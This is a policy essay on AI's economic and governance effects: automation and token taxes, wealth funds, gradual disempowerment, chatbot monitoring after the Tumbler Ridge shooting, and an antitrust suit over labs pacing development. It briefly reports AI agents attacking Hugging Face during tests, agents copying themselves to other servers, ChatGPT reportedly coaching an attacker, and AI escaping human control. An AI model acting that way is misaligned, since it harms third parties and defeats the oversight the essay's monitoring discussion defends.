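A robot tax charges employers for owning or using automated equipment. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed excise taxes on automating technology and an end to full deductions for equipment, according to the Tax Foundation, a think tank that calls these policies punitive. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates also supports taxing robots.

A tax on automation is hard to define. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, who heads the think tank American Action Forum, asked "What counts as one robot?" in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). A robotic arm in a warehouse is an easy case, but an accounting program is harder because it may replace one bookkeeper and make another more productive.

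A flat robot tax would also apply to machines that are far better than people at a task, such as a robot that welds car bodies. Acemoglu and colleagues would tax only the automation of tasks that people still do comparatively well, and might subsidise the welding robot. Katz doubted that tax officials could tell the two kinds of automation apart, and expected firms to relabel their equipment to get the lower rate. He also cited French research in which automation raised employment in industries that faced foreign competition, probably because it helped them keep their customers. A robot tax could reduce employment in such industries.

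#### Token taxes

AI companies already count tokens to bill their largest customers, which makes tokens easier to tax than robots. In May 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested that companies like his could pay the government about 3% of their revenue from AI models. On August 6, 2026, three Democrats led by Representative Greg Casar introduced a similar bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026).

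The bill described in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) would initially charge large AI companies 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is greater. A company with tokens worth $11 billion and AI revenue of $10 billion would owe $300 million, because 3% of its revenue is more than 2% of its token value ($220 million). The rates would rise if unemployment went above 5%. The money would pay for jobs in areas such as housing construction, child care and elder care.

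Linking the tax rate to unemployment is sensible given the uncertain evidence, because the tax stays low if the predictions of mass job losses are wrong. The weakness is that unemployment may not rise even if young people lose access to good careers, as the payroll and graduate studies together suggest.

Rep. Greg Casar's office says in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) that the tax would also save jobs by offsetting the tax break for automation. At the starting rates, it would save very few. Even if the machine in the earlier example were entirely an AI service and its seller passed on the full 3% tax, the firm's cost would rise from 115.5 to about 119, still well below the 128 it pays for a worker.

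Some economists would rather not discourage automation at all. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, support token taxes on consumers but would exempt businesses. Otherwise a software company would pay tax on the AI that writes its code, a bank would pay tax on the AI it uses alongside that software, and the bank's customers would bear both. A consumer tax avoids this build-up and raises money without slowing investment. It also leaves employers' incentive to replace workers unchanged. Korinek holds an unpaid position on an Anthropic advisory council, but the company had no say in the analysis.

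Companies could avoid a token tax by downloading a free open-weight model and running it themselves. Casar's bill would tax a company that does this to reduce its workforce costs, but that purpose is difficult to prove. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment fell through reduced hiring, and an employer can always give another reason for not filling a vacancy. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) argues that governments could enforce the tax with the tools they might use to monitor large-scale computing. Those tools would work better on big data centres than on a model running in an office.

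#### Higher taxes on capital

Another approach is to tax the income from AI wherever it ends up. About three-quarters of US federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, so if income moves from wages to profits, the government could collect less while the economy grows. Raising the corporate tax rate would not help much at first. Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and therefore pay no federal corporate income tax. Their owners have still become much richer because the shares have risen in value. The United States normally taxes such gains only when the owner sells, and if the owner dies first, the heirs can escape tax on the gain entirely.

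ITEP, a tax policy institute, therefore wants Congress to tax more of these gains as they build up or when they pass to heirs. Amodei has named a higher capital gains tax as one way to pay for income support. Two Brookings economists, Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon, also prefer broader capital taxes to a special tax on AI. They expect that an AI tax would slow adoption and raise too little to make much difference to the national debt.

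Senate Democrats have proposed something narrower. Ron Wyden wants to end several tax breaks for data centres, including the immediate deduction, and to tax their operators' gross receipts. The Tax Foundation objects that this could push data centres abroad, and would rather tax the resulting profits. Scott Lincicome of the libertarian Cato Institute also worries about driving them away, but thinks demand is strong enough that companies would build them without subsidies. If he is right, ending the subsidies is the cheapest reform, since the government would stop paying for data centres that companies would build anyway.

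Korinek and Lockwood would tax *economic rents*, which are returns above the minimum needed to make an investment worthwhile. If investors would have funded a model for a 10% return and it earns 40%, a tax on the extra 30 points would not have stopped them. But it is hard to work out afterwards what return they needed, especially in an industry where most ventures may fail.

#### Public wealth funds

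A public wealth fund gives people a share of AI companies' value instead of a share of their taxes. Sanders's U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would require companies with more than $200 million in annual AI receipts to give the government half of their equity by issuing new shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the government. It would keep all its cash, but each existing investor's percentage stake would halve. The bill also covers data centres, AI chips and advanced robotics, although news reports have described it as a tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Larger groups would have to split off their AI businesses.

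The fund could pay out 5% of its value each year, and Sanders estimated an initial payment of about $1,000 per person. Paying that to roughly 340 million Americans would take $340 billion a year. The fund would need to hold $6.8 trillion, which requires companies worth $13.6 trillion. The fund could not be forced to sell shares to make these payments, so the money would have to come mainly from dividends. Few large technology companies pay dividends close to 5% of their value, and Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that he admitted many AI firms are not profitable. Payments could also vary widely. Alaska's oil fund paid each resident $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

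Taking half of an existing company does not change its past investments, but it would change future ones. The owner of an AI start-up with receipts of $190 million would have a reason to stop growing it, and investors would expect to lose half of any company that succeeded. The bill's rules against moving offshore would be much harder to apply to a company that started abroad.

The bill would also give the public control through a seven-member commission, which would vote the fund's shares and appoint directors who could put worker welfare and public safety ahead of profit. These directors could help prevent loss of control by refusing to release a dangerous model. But every delay would reduce the payments that voters expect. This conflict of interest may weaken safety regulation by a government that depends on AI dividends.

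The general idea has support well beyond the left. OpenAI has proposed a fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, and Trump has talked of giving the public "pieces" of AI companies. Neither has endorsed anything like Sanders's terms. Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) argue in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* that a tax is the best way to make the public a co-owner. A fund that bought its shares at market price would frighten investors less, but taxpayers would have to provide the money first.

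#### Cash transfers

Amodei wrote in June 2026 that if AI permanently reduces demand for labour, many people will probably need long-term income support, perhaps through a universal basic income. Elon Musk has also called for federal cheques. Cash is simple to distribute and lets people decide what they need, but a payment large enough to live on would cost far more than any current proposal would raise. Giving every American $1,000 a month would cost about $4.1 trillion a year. A 3% tax on, say, $200 billion of AI revenue would raise $6 billion, or about $18 per person for the year.

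Experiments suggest that moderate payments reduce work only slightly. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt et al., 2024) reports on a trial that gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years. Recipients worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week than a comparison group. But they knew the payments would end, and most could still find jobs, so the trial provides little evidence about the effects of a permanent income in an economy with far less work.

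Casar's bill would create jobs instead. That would suit people who want work and areas that need carers or housing, and it would keep recipients' skills in use. It would be a poor fit for people who can't work. If the worst forecasts came true, the government would also have to find millions of useful jobs quickly.

### Whether redistribution belongs in the tax system

Governments could instead try to protect workers by restricting automation. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell made the classic case against this kind of policy in *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax in Redistributing Income* (1994). They argued that a legal rule that takes more from people as they earn more discourages work just as an income tax does, and also distorts the activity it regulates. A tax that redistributed the same amount would discourage work without adding the second distortion, so they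 concluded that governments should choose efficient rules and redistribute through taxes and transfers.

Suppose software that costs $30,000 a year can replace a worker who earns $50,000 and whose next-best job pays $40,000. A ban on the software saves the worker $10,000 but costs the company $20,000. If the government instead allows the software, taxes the company $12,000 and pays that to the worker, both are better off than under the ban, because the worker ends up with $52,000 and the company still saves $8,000.

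The argument is convincing where a rule has little to do with wages, as with safety tests for frontier models. It applies differently to discrimination rules, which protect equal treatment as well as income. For automation, critics have three main replies.

The most common reply is that the compensation may never arrive. In the example, the ban is better for the worker than software with no payment, and Congress has not passed any of the bills that would fund a payment. Acemoglu and colleagues support this reply with a model in which an automation tax is unnecessary if the main tax rates are right, but helps if politics keeps them wrong. Kaplow and Shavell's defenders can answer that a legislature unwilling to tax AI companies is unlikely to restrict them either. California's legislature is an exception, since it has limited automated firing without creating an AI dividend. But an automation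 tax needs the same votes in Congress as any other tax.

A stronger reply is that automation may create no gain to share when workers have bargaining power. Suppose the worker in the example could earn only $25,000 elsewhere, and is paid more than that now because of a union or a long career at the firm. The company still saves $20,000 by automating, but the worker loses $25,000, so no tax on the saving could fully compensate the worker. Society spends $30,000 on software to replace labour that would produce $25,000 elsewhere. Acemoglu argued in 2021 that firms will automate in such cases to take income from workers, even when total income shrinks. A tax or rule that discouraged this would improve efficiency as well as equality. Regulators would still struggle to identify these cases, because a company's accounts don't show what its workers could earn elsewhere.

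Taxes work less well when capital can move abroad. If a country taxes AI profits and the companies leave, the remaining workers may bear much of the cost through lower wages. Companies can also leave to avoid regulation that applies in the country where they develop AI, so capital mobility is a better argument for taxing things that can't easily move, such as land or sales to local customers, than for regulation. A token tax at the point of sale is a reasonably good example of such a tax.

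On balance, Kaplow and Shavell are right about most regulation, but their argument is weakest where wages include a premium that automation would remove. The best-supported first step is to reduce the tax advantage that machines have over workers. This would remove a distortion instead of adding one, and officials would not have to decide which machines count as robots.

### Gradual disempowerment

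Redistribution assumes that governments will keep wanting to share the gains. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) question this in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that states serve ordinary people partly because they need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and that companies do so partly because they need workers and customers. If AI can do the work of employees, soldiers and officials, states and companies will need people less. People could then lose influence over their institutions step by step, even if no AI system rebels and every step looks reasonable at the time.

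In a hypothetical country, the government gets most of its revenue from five AI companies. A general strike no longer threatens its budget, but a complaint from one of the companies does. The government gives them cheap land and power, and they grow. Citizens can still vote, but AI systems write most of the news they read and most of the laws their representatives pass. After twenty years, the government cuts payments to the public to build more data centres, and citizens have little left to bargain with.

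This differs from the loss of control that most safety laws address. Each AI system might obey its owner perfectly, so nobody would have an incident to report under SB 53, and the EU's tests for deception and self-replication would not detect the problem. Acemoglu had similarly argued that democracy depends partly on labour and capital holding each other in check, so automation could damage it by making labour dispensable. Korinek and Lockwood consider a later stage in which AI systems run companies themselves and reinvest nearly everything. Such companies would produce little taxable profit, so even a government that wanted to pay its citizens would need a new tax on the resources that AI systems accumulate.

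One objection is that political power does not depend on having a job. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in many democracies are afraid to cut their benefits. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in societies that still need workers, and that those workers want the pension system to last because they expect to retire. Nobody knows how pensioners would fare if almost everyone else did little paid work too.

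A closer comparison is with oil states, several of which live on oil revenue instead of taxes and give their citizens money but little say in government. Norway is also rich in oil but is firmly democratic, probably because it had strong institutions before it found oil. This suggests that a democracy could survive dependence on AI revenue, but that countries should strengthen their institutions before that revenue arrives.

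Critics also doubt that labour will become dispensable. People may always prefer human nurses, teachers and performers, and the employment evidence so far shows nothing close to mass displacement. AI could also strengthen citizens, for example by helping a small campaign group read a thousand-page budget. These are good reasons to think the outcome is far from certain, but weaker reasons to ignore the risk, because people would find it hardest to regain influence after losing it.

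The argument also affects how a government should share the gains. A future legislature could cancel a monthly payment in a single budget, and the recipients might have no way to resist. Amodei's essay mentions universal capital accounts as an alternative to a basic income. If people owned the assets outright, a government would have to take their property to cut them off, which courts and voters usually resist more strongly. But one person's account would give them almost no influence over how an AI company behaves. Sanders's fund would have half the votes, but the president and the Senate would choose its commissioners, and these are the institutions that, according to the theory, will stop listening to citizens.

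## Monitoring users for danger and the cost to privacy

Chatbot companies scan conversations for signs of danger and sometimes report users to the police. This may save lives, but it means reading what people thought was private. OpenAI has faced complaints about both privacy and safety. In 2025 a court made it keep chats that users had deleted, and some users objected that this was mass surveillance. In February 2026 news reports revealed that it had banned a user who later committed a mass killing, but had not told the police, and victims' families sued.

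### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | OpenAI's automated system flags a ChatGPT account over conversations about gun violence. Staff review it and ban the user, but do not tell the police |
| February 10, 2026 | The user kills eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school, and then herself |
| February 21 | News reports reveal the ban |
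| February 24 | Canadian ministers question OpenAI in Ottawa |
| February 26 | OpenAI discloses that the attacker had a second account |
| June 10 | The government introduces Bill C-34, which would regulate chatbots |
| September | British Columbia's privacy commissioner orders OpenAI to hand over information |
| November 18 | OpenAI asks a US court to dismiss all 41 lawsuits over the shooting |

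Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) was among the first reports of the ban. Five days later, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not gone to the police because its reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for doing so. However, according to McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, the plaintiffs claim that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities.

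The ban itself did not work either. The attacker opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police released her name.

More surveillance of ChatGPT would probably not have helped in June 2025, because OpenAI's software had already flagged the account and its staff had read the chats. The company fell short afterwards, when it decided whom to tell and failed to keep a banned user out. Nobody knows whether the police could have prevented the attack. JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports that a coroner's inquest will examine the role of AI, how the attacker got her weapons and what mental health care was available.

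OpenAI had already relaxed its threshold by the time of the letter. Reviewers can now refer a user even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and O'Leary wrote that the company would have reported the account under these criteria. She also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised to the town. DW reported that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

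In October OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. It would also answer more cautiously when a user's recent chats showed warning signs of violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026).

### Canada's response

Federal ministers told OpenAI they would legislate if it did not change its procedures quickly, The Logic reported. In March the AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked the company to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the national police, the RCMP (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). Eby wanted a national minimum threshold for reporting. He said AI companies can't be trusted to set their own (CP24, 2026).

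Bill C-34 sets no such threshold. According to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), it would require a chatbot company to publish its criteria for notifying the police, "if any", and statistics on the notifications it makes. A company with no criteria could apparently comply by saying so. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) describes this as a duty to disclose policies rather than to report incidents.

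The bill is stricter about what happens inside the chat. If a user expresses an intention to commit suicide or seriously harm someone, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service with a human available at that moment. The maximum penalty for a violation is C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Osler notes that the bill doesn't require companies to search proactively for harmful content. In practice, though, a chatbot can't interrupt a user who threatens to kill someone unless software checks every message.

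British Columbia welcomed the bill but wanted it to go further (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). After media reports in September suggested that ChatGPT had coached the attacker, the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, asked the federal government to make AI companies accountable under the Criminal Code (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety that autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant Bill C-34 or a new law (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

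The bill was still in committee on December 1. Geist (2026), in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, told the committee that the bill leaves 50 key decisions for later, including 31 to be made by a regulator that does not yet exist.

### How a conversation reaches the police

Most large chatbot companies use some version of the same process:

1. A classifier, often a small language model, scores conversations for signs of violence, child abuse or other prohibited uses.
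2. If the score is high enough, a human reviewer reads the conversation and perhaps the user's earlier ones.
3. The reviewer dismisses the alarm, or the company warns the user or bans the account.
4. If the reviewer thinks someone is in serious danger, the company may send the user's details and the relevant chats to the police.

A Florida case from 2026 went through all four steps. A financial analyst told ChatGPT several times that he planned to kill his former girlfriend, and described waiting for her with flowers and a gun in her gym's car park. OpenAI's software flagged the chats, reviewers read them, and the company told the FBI. According to the Chinese news site Huxiu, local detectives received the chats about six days before they arrested him, and compared them with text messages he had sent her. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. Anthropic has also reported a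 user, a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Claude about her violent ideas (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*).

US law permits these reports but does not require them. The Stored Communications Act lets a company disclose a user's messages in an emergency. OpenAI (2025) applies this provision to emergencies "involving danger of death or serious physical injury".

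OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. The company gave no baseline, so nobody outside it can tell whether this is a sharp increase (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). A Community Safety Report that OpenAI plans to publish in 2027 may help answer this (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*).

Company referrals may already bring more conversations to the police than warrants do. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports 146 government requests for the content of users' data and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. American police normally need a judge's approval to demand someone's chats, but no judge is involved when a company volunteers them.

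How long companies keep conversations also affects privacy. The periods below come from the companies' consumer policies as they stood in late 2025.

| Company | Ordinary chats | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Longer for legal or security reasons |
| Anthropic | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to five years in training data if the user allows it. Up to two years for flagged chats, and seven for their safety scores |
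| Google | 18 months by default, or up to 72 hours if the user turns off saved activity | Up to three years for chats that human reviewers have seen |

A false alarm can therefore reduce a user's privacy even if it has no other consequences. Anthropic could keep a mistakenly flagged chat for two years after the user thought it was deleted.

### The order to keep deleted chats

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other news organisations brought similar cases. The plaintiffs suspected that some people used ChatGPT to get around paywalls and then deleted the evidence. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had asked it to erase.

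The order covered users of the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and most businesses that connected their software to OpenAI's models. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, the education version, or customers whose contracts required OpenAI to store nothing. People using the free version therefore lost some privacy that large organisations with negotiated contracts kept.

OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users. One user who tried to intervene called the order a mass surveillance programme. Wang rejected that description on the grounds that a private company was holding the data for one lawsuit. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. OpenAI kept the chats in a separate store that only a small legal and security team could open.

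The duty to keep new chats ended on September 26, 2025, after the two sides reached an agreement. OpenAI went back to deleting chats within 30 days, but it still had to keep those it had already preserved.

By then the dispute had moved on to how many chats the newspapers could examine. They had asked for 120 million, and OpenAI had offered a random sample of 20 million with names and other identifiers removed. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only relevant conversations, arguing that more than 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with the case. In November 2025 Wang ordered it to hand over the whole sample, and Stein affirmed her decision on January 5, 2026. He reasoned that the users had given their messages to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose phone calls the government had secretly recorded.

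The newspapers had a reasonable argument for seeing everything. If OpenAI chose the search terms, it would decide what evidence its opponents saw, and chats that copied no articles could also be relevant to its defence. A confidentiality order limits who can read the sample, but removing names gives weaker protection than it once did, because language models can now use details in posts to link anonymous Reddit histories to each other. Someone who describes a rare illness, a small town and a divorce may be easy to identify.

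The users had no say in this. A court can override a company's promise to delete data, and chats kept for safety reviews can later become evidence in other people's lawsuits.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Suppose one user in a million is planning serious violence, and a classifier catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. These three rates are assumptions chosen to favour the classifier, and no company has published real ones.

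| | Planning violence | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,200 | 1,199,998,800 |
| Flagged | 1,188 | about 1,200,000 |
| Not flagged | 12 | about 1,198,800,000 |

The classifier finds about 1,190 real cases among 1.2 million alarms, or about one in a thousand. Nearly all the alarms are false, even though the tool sounds 99% accurate, because people who are planning violence are so rare. For half of the alarms to be real, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in a million, a thousandth of the assumed rate.

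Human reviewers have to find the real cases. If checking each alarm takes three minutes, 1.2 million alarms take about 60,000 hours, a week's work for 1,500 people. OpenAI's team seems to be far smaller. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes "a tiny group" that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read.

A company can reduce the workload by making the classifier stricter, but it will miss more real cases. Suppose a stricter setting wrongly flags 0.001% of innocent users and catches 60% of those planning violence. It produces about 12,000 false alarms instead of 1.2 million, but it finds 720 real cases instead of 1,188, so it misses 468 people the looser setting would have caught.

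Two hundred referrals in three months is very few compared with any of these figures. Perhaps far fewer than one user in a million is planning violence, or perhaps people planning it rarely tell a chatbot. OpenAI may also be missing many of them. Its published numbers don't show which of these explanations is right.

False alarms will also affect some people more than others. Crime novelists, war reporters and people with distressing intrusive thoughts all write about violence they don't intend to commit. People with intrusive thoughts may need to talk about them, and could stop if they believed that a stranger would read the conversation and might call the police. Huxiu raises the related concern that people who pose a real risk will learn to hide it.

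### Monitoring AI agents

Companies also monitor AI agents for unintended behaviour. Here they suspect the model rather than the user, who has usually done nothing wrong. An alarm may lead them to stop the agent or retrain it, whereas monitoring for misuse may lead to a ban or a visit from the police.

Monitoring an agent still captures the user's data. Suppose someone asks an agent to sort a year of medical bills and file an insurance claim. To tell whether the agent has strayed, a monitor must compare its actions with the request, so it reads the instructions, the bills, the agent's reasoning and any email from the doctor. It may capture more than a misuse classifier would, because an agent can open thousands of files whose contents the user never typed into a chat. Some of those files will contain information about other people, who never agreed to the monitoring.

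Monitoring conflicts much less with privacy during internal testing. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were working on test problems, so OpenAI could have watched them far more closely without reading customers' chats. The European Commission has asked developers how they monitor the use of their models, and it could reasonably press for complete logs of internal tests while accepting less complete logs from products in use.

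For those products, companies could check an agent's actions before looking at the content it handles. An agent filing an insurance claim has no reason to copy itself to another server, and a monitor can detect such copying without opening the bills. However, some bad behaviour, such as sending an email to the wrong person, looks the same as ordinary activity when only the actions are checked.

Companies could also promise to use agent monitoring only to correct the agent, but that promise would be hard to keep. If a reviewer checking an agent's work found a plan for a shooting, few people would want the reviewer to ignore it, and ignoring it could expose the company to lawsuits like those over Tumbler Ridge.

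### Aggregate analysis and short retention

In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system it built to study how people use Claude without having staff read individual conversations. Claude summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Clio groups similar summaries, and Claude writes a description of each group. Clio discards groups that come from too few accounts, and Claude checks the remaining descriptions for anything that could identify a person. Anthropic's analysts see descriptions such as "people asking for help with tax forms" and how common each use is.

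Clio has been useful for safety as well as research. It revealed a network of accounts using similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, although each conversation looked harmless by itself. It also found groups of harmless conversations that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged, such as questions about combat in *Dungeons & Dragons*. Fixing such errors means that reviewers read fewer innocent people's chats.

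But Clio could not have found the Tumbler Ridge attacker, who acted alone, because it protects privacy by discarding whatever is specific to a few people. Differential privacy has the same limitation, because it is designed to hide any one person's contribution. Aggregate methods can improve classifiers and can replace human reading when a company wants to understand trends or coordinated abuse, but finding one dangerous person still requires individual review.

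Deleting chats quickly protects users from leaks, lawsuits and future policy changes, since nobody can demand a chat that no longer exists. But it also limits a company's ability to review old chats again. OpenAI could do what Solomon asked only if it still had a year of flagged messages. A sensible compromise is to scan chats as they happen, delete the unflagged ones quickly and keep the flagged ones longer. Under the assumptions above, a company would then keep about 0.1% of users' chats instead of all of them. It should also delete a flagged chat soon after a reviewer clears it, although Solomon's request shows why a government might object.

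### Independent review

A company's own staff decide which users to report, and outsiders rarely learn when they report a harmless user or miss a dangerous one. OpenAI now consults mental health and behavioural experts it chooses itself on difficult cases.

British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI in February about its policies and its chatbot's interactions with the attacker, opened an investigation in June after the company did not comply, and in September ordered it to answer. OpenAI has asked the province's supreme court to review the order, The Canadian Press reported on October 30. In California, it is also trying to stop the release of thousands of messages between the attacker and ChatGPT. OpenAI had good reason to cite privacy when it defended millions of uninvolved users against the newspapers, but the argument is less convincing against a privacy regulator that wants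 to examine one dead user's chats after a mass killing.

Outside reviewers would need to choose carefully which conversations to read. In a random sample of 1,000 alarms, under the assumptions above, they would expect to find about one real case and would read 999 innocent people's conversations in the process. They would learn more from the much smaller set of cases in which the company's staff disagreed about whether to call the police. The Tumbler Ridge account would have been one of these if the plaintiffs are right about the two employees. Reviewers should also check a sample of the referrals, since someone wrongly reported may never find out why the police came.

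### A legal threshold for referral

Some of the plaintiffs argue that California law already required OpenAI to act. In the 1976 case *Tarasoff*, a patient had told his therapist that he intended to kill a woman, and later killed her. The state's supreme court held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect people their patients threaten. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argues that ChatGPT played a role similar to a therapist's for some users, including the attacker. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. It also claims that conversations with chatbots have the same free speech protection as books and video games.

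OpenAI is right that the comparison with therapists is imperfect. A therapist knows a few dozen patients well, while a reviewer may see one alarming conversation from a stranger. California also limits therapists' liability to threats against a reasonably identifiable victim, so Stacey's argument will be harder to make if the chats named no target. But OpenAI had more than a classifier's score, and if its own reviewers concluded that a user was dangerous, the number of other users does not explain why it kept quiet.

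Duties to warn can also backfire. *Doing Their Duty* (2014), by the economist Griffin Edwards, compared US states and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn of threats raised homicides by about 5%. Patients may have stopped confiding in therapists, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. This is one study, and it covers therapy rather than chatbots, but chatbot users could also stop confiding.

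Privacy advocates worry that penalties will push companies to report too much. The Epoch Times article *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, republished by the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian civil liberties group, argues that unclear duties and large fines will lead companies to monitor more conversations and pass more of them to the police. In March Geist proposed starting with a law that makes companies fully disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them. Bill C-34 roughly follows that approach on police referrals. Disclosure would let the public compare companies, but it would not have made OpenAI report the attacker.

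A law that ordered companies to search for threats would raise a constitutional problem. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill engages. This right restrains the state, so it does not normally apply to a company that scans its own service by choice. If the state ordered the scan, a court might treat the company as acting for the police. US law avoids this problem with child sexual abuse material by requiring companies to report what they find but not to look for it. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. If lawmakers required companies to report every violent threat, the police could receive a similar number of reports, most of them about people who were joking, angry or writing fiction.

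The best option is probably a narrow duty for companies to notify the police when a trained reviewer concludes that a user poses a serious and credible threat to someone's life, even if the user has not named a date or a target. An automated alarm alone would not be enough. Reviewers would need legal protection for honest mistakes, whether they report a harmless user or miss a dangerous one, or they would report far too many users to be safe. Such a law would give Eby his common standard and keep nearly all false alarms away from the police.

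A reporting requirement would also give companies a reason to review fewer conversations, since they would have to report only what they found. SB 53 similarly gives AI developers a reason to assess fewer risks. Lawmakers could require a minimum level of review, but that would mean ordering companies to read people's chats.

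## Slowing AI development and the concentration of the industry

In September 2026 the heads of four leading AI companies spoke in favour of slowing AI development, and some of their customers sued. A slowdown might give safety research time to catch up, but competition law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to produce less. Rules on control and privacy can also weaken competition, because large companies can more easily afford to comply than small ones. Models that anyone can download help counter concentration in the industry, but nobody can recall them if they turn out to be dangerous.

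### The subscribers' lawsuit

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 12, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, the attack on Hugging Face had convinced Amodei that a swarm of agents that was more capable but no better aligned could do catastrophic damage. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then seek a deal with authoritarian states. Anthropic unilaterally committed to admitting outside evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day.

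Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in federal court in Northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. They argue that the essay and the replies amounted to an agreement to slow down that would make their subscriptions less valuable. They trace the coordination to a July statement by AI staff, which described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The AI Daily Brief reports that more than 1,100 people signed it, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI.

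The plaintiffs object to rival companies agreeing among themselves to slow down. They accept that any company may slow down by itself, and they don't object to companies lobbying for regulation or asking for an antitrust exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, shares Amodei's fear that AI could escape human control, but thinks private agreements between the companies make this more likely.

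The companies' best defence is probably that they never agreed to anything. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), phone and internet subscribers accused regional phone companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territories. The Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed because similar behaviour is not enough without facts that suggest an agreement. Three AI executives praised a rival's essay, but as far as anyone has reported, they did not agree on a date, a limit or a penalty for not complying.

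The plaintiffs can reply that a public offer followed by three public acceptances is more than similar behaviour. They may also point to Altman's remark that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation "to begin the work of providing this confidence". The remark more naturally means that OpenAI can improve its own safety without anyone's permission, a point the plaintiffs accept. The plaintiffs would have to show that an agreement, rather than each company's own caution, made their subscriptions worse. The case is at an early stage, with no reported ruling on the claim or the proposed class.

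### What competition law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, meaning they won't consider any justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

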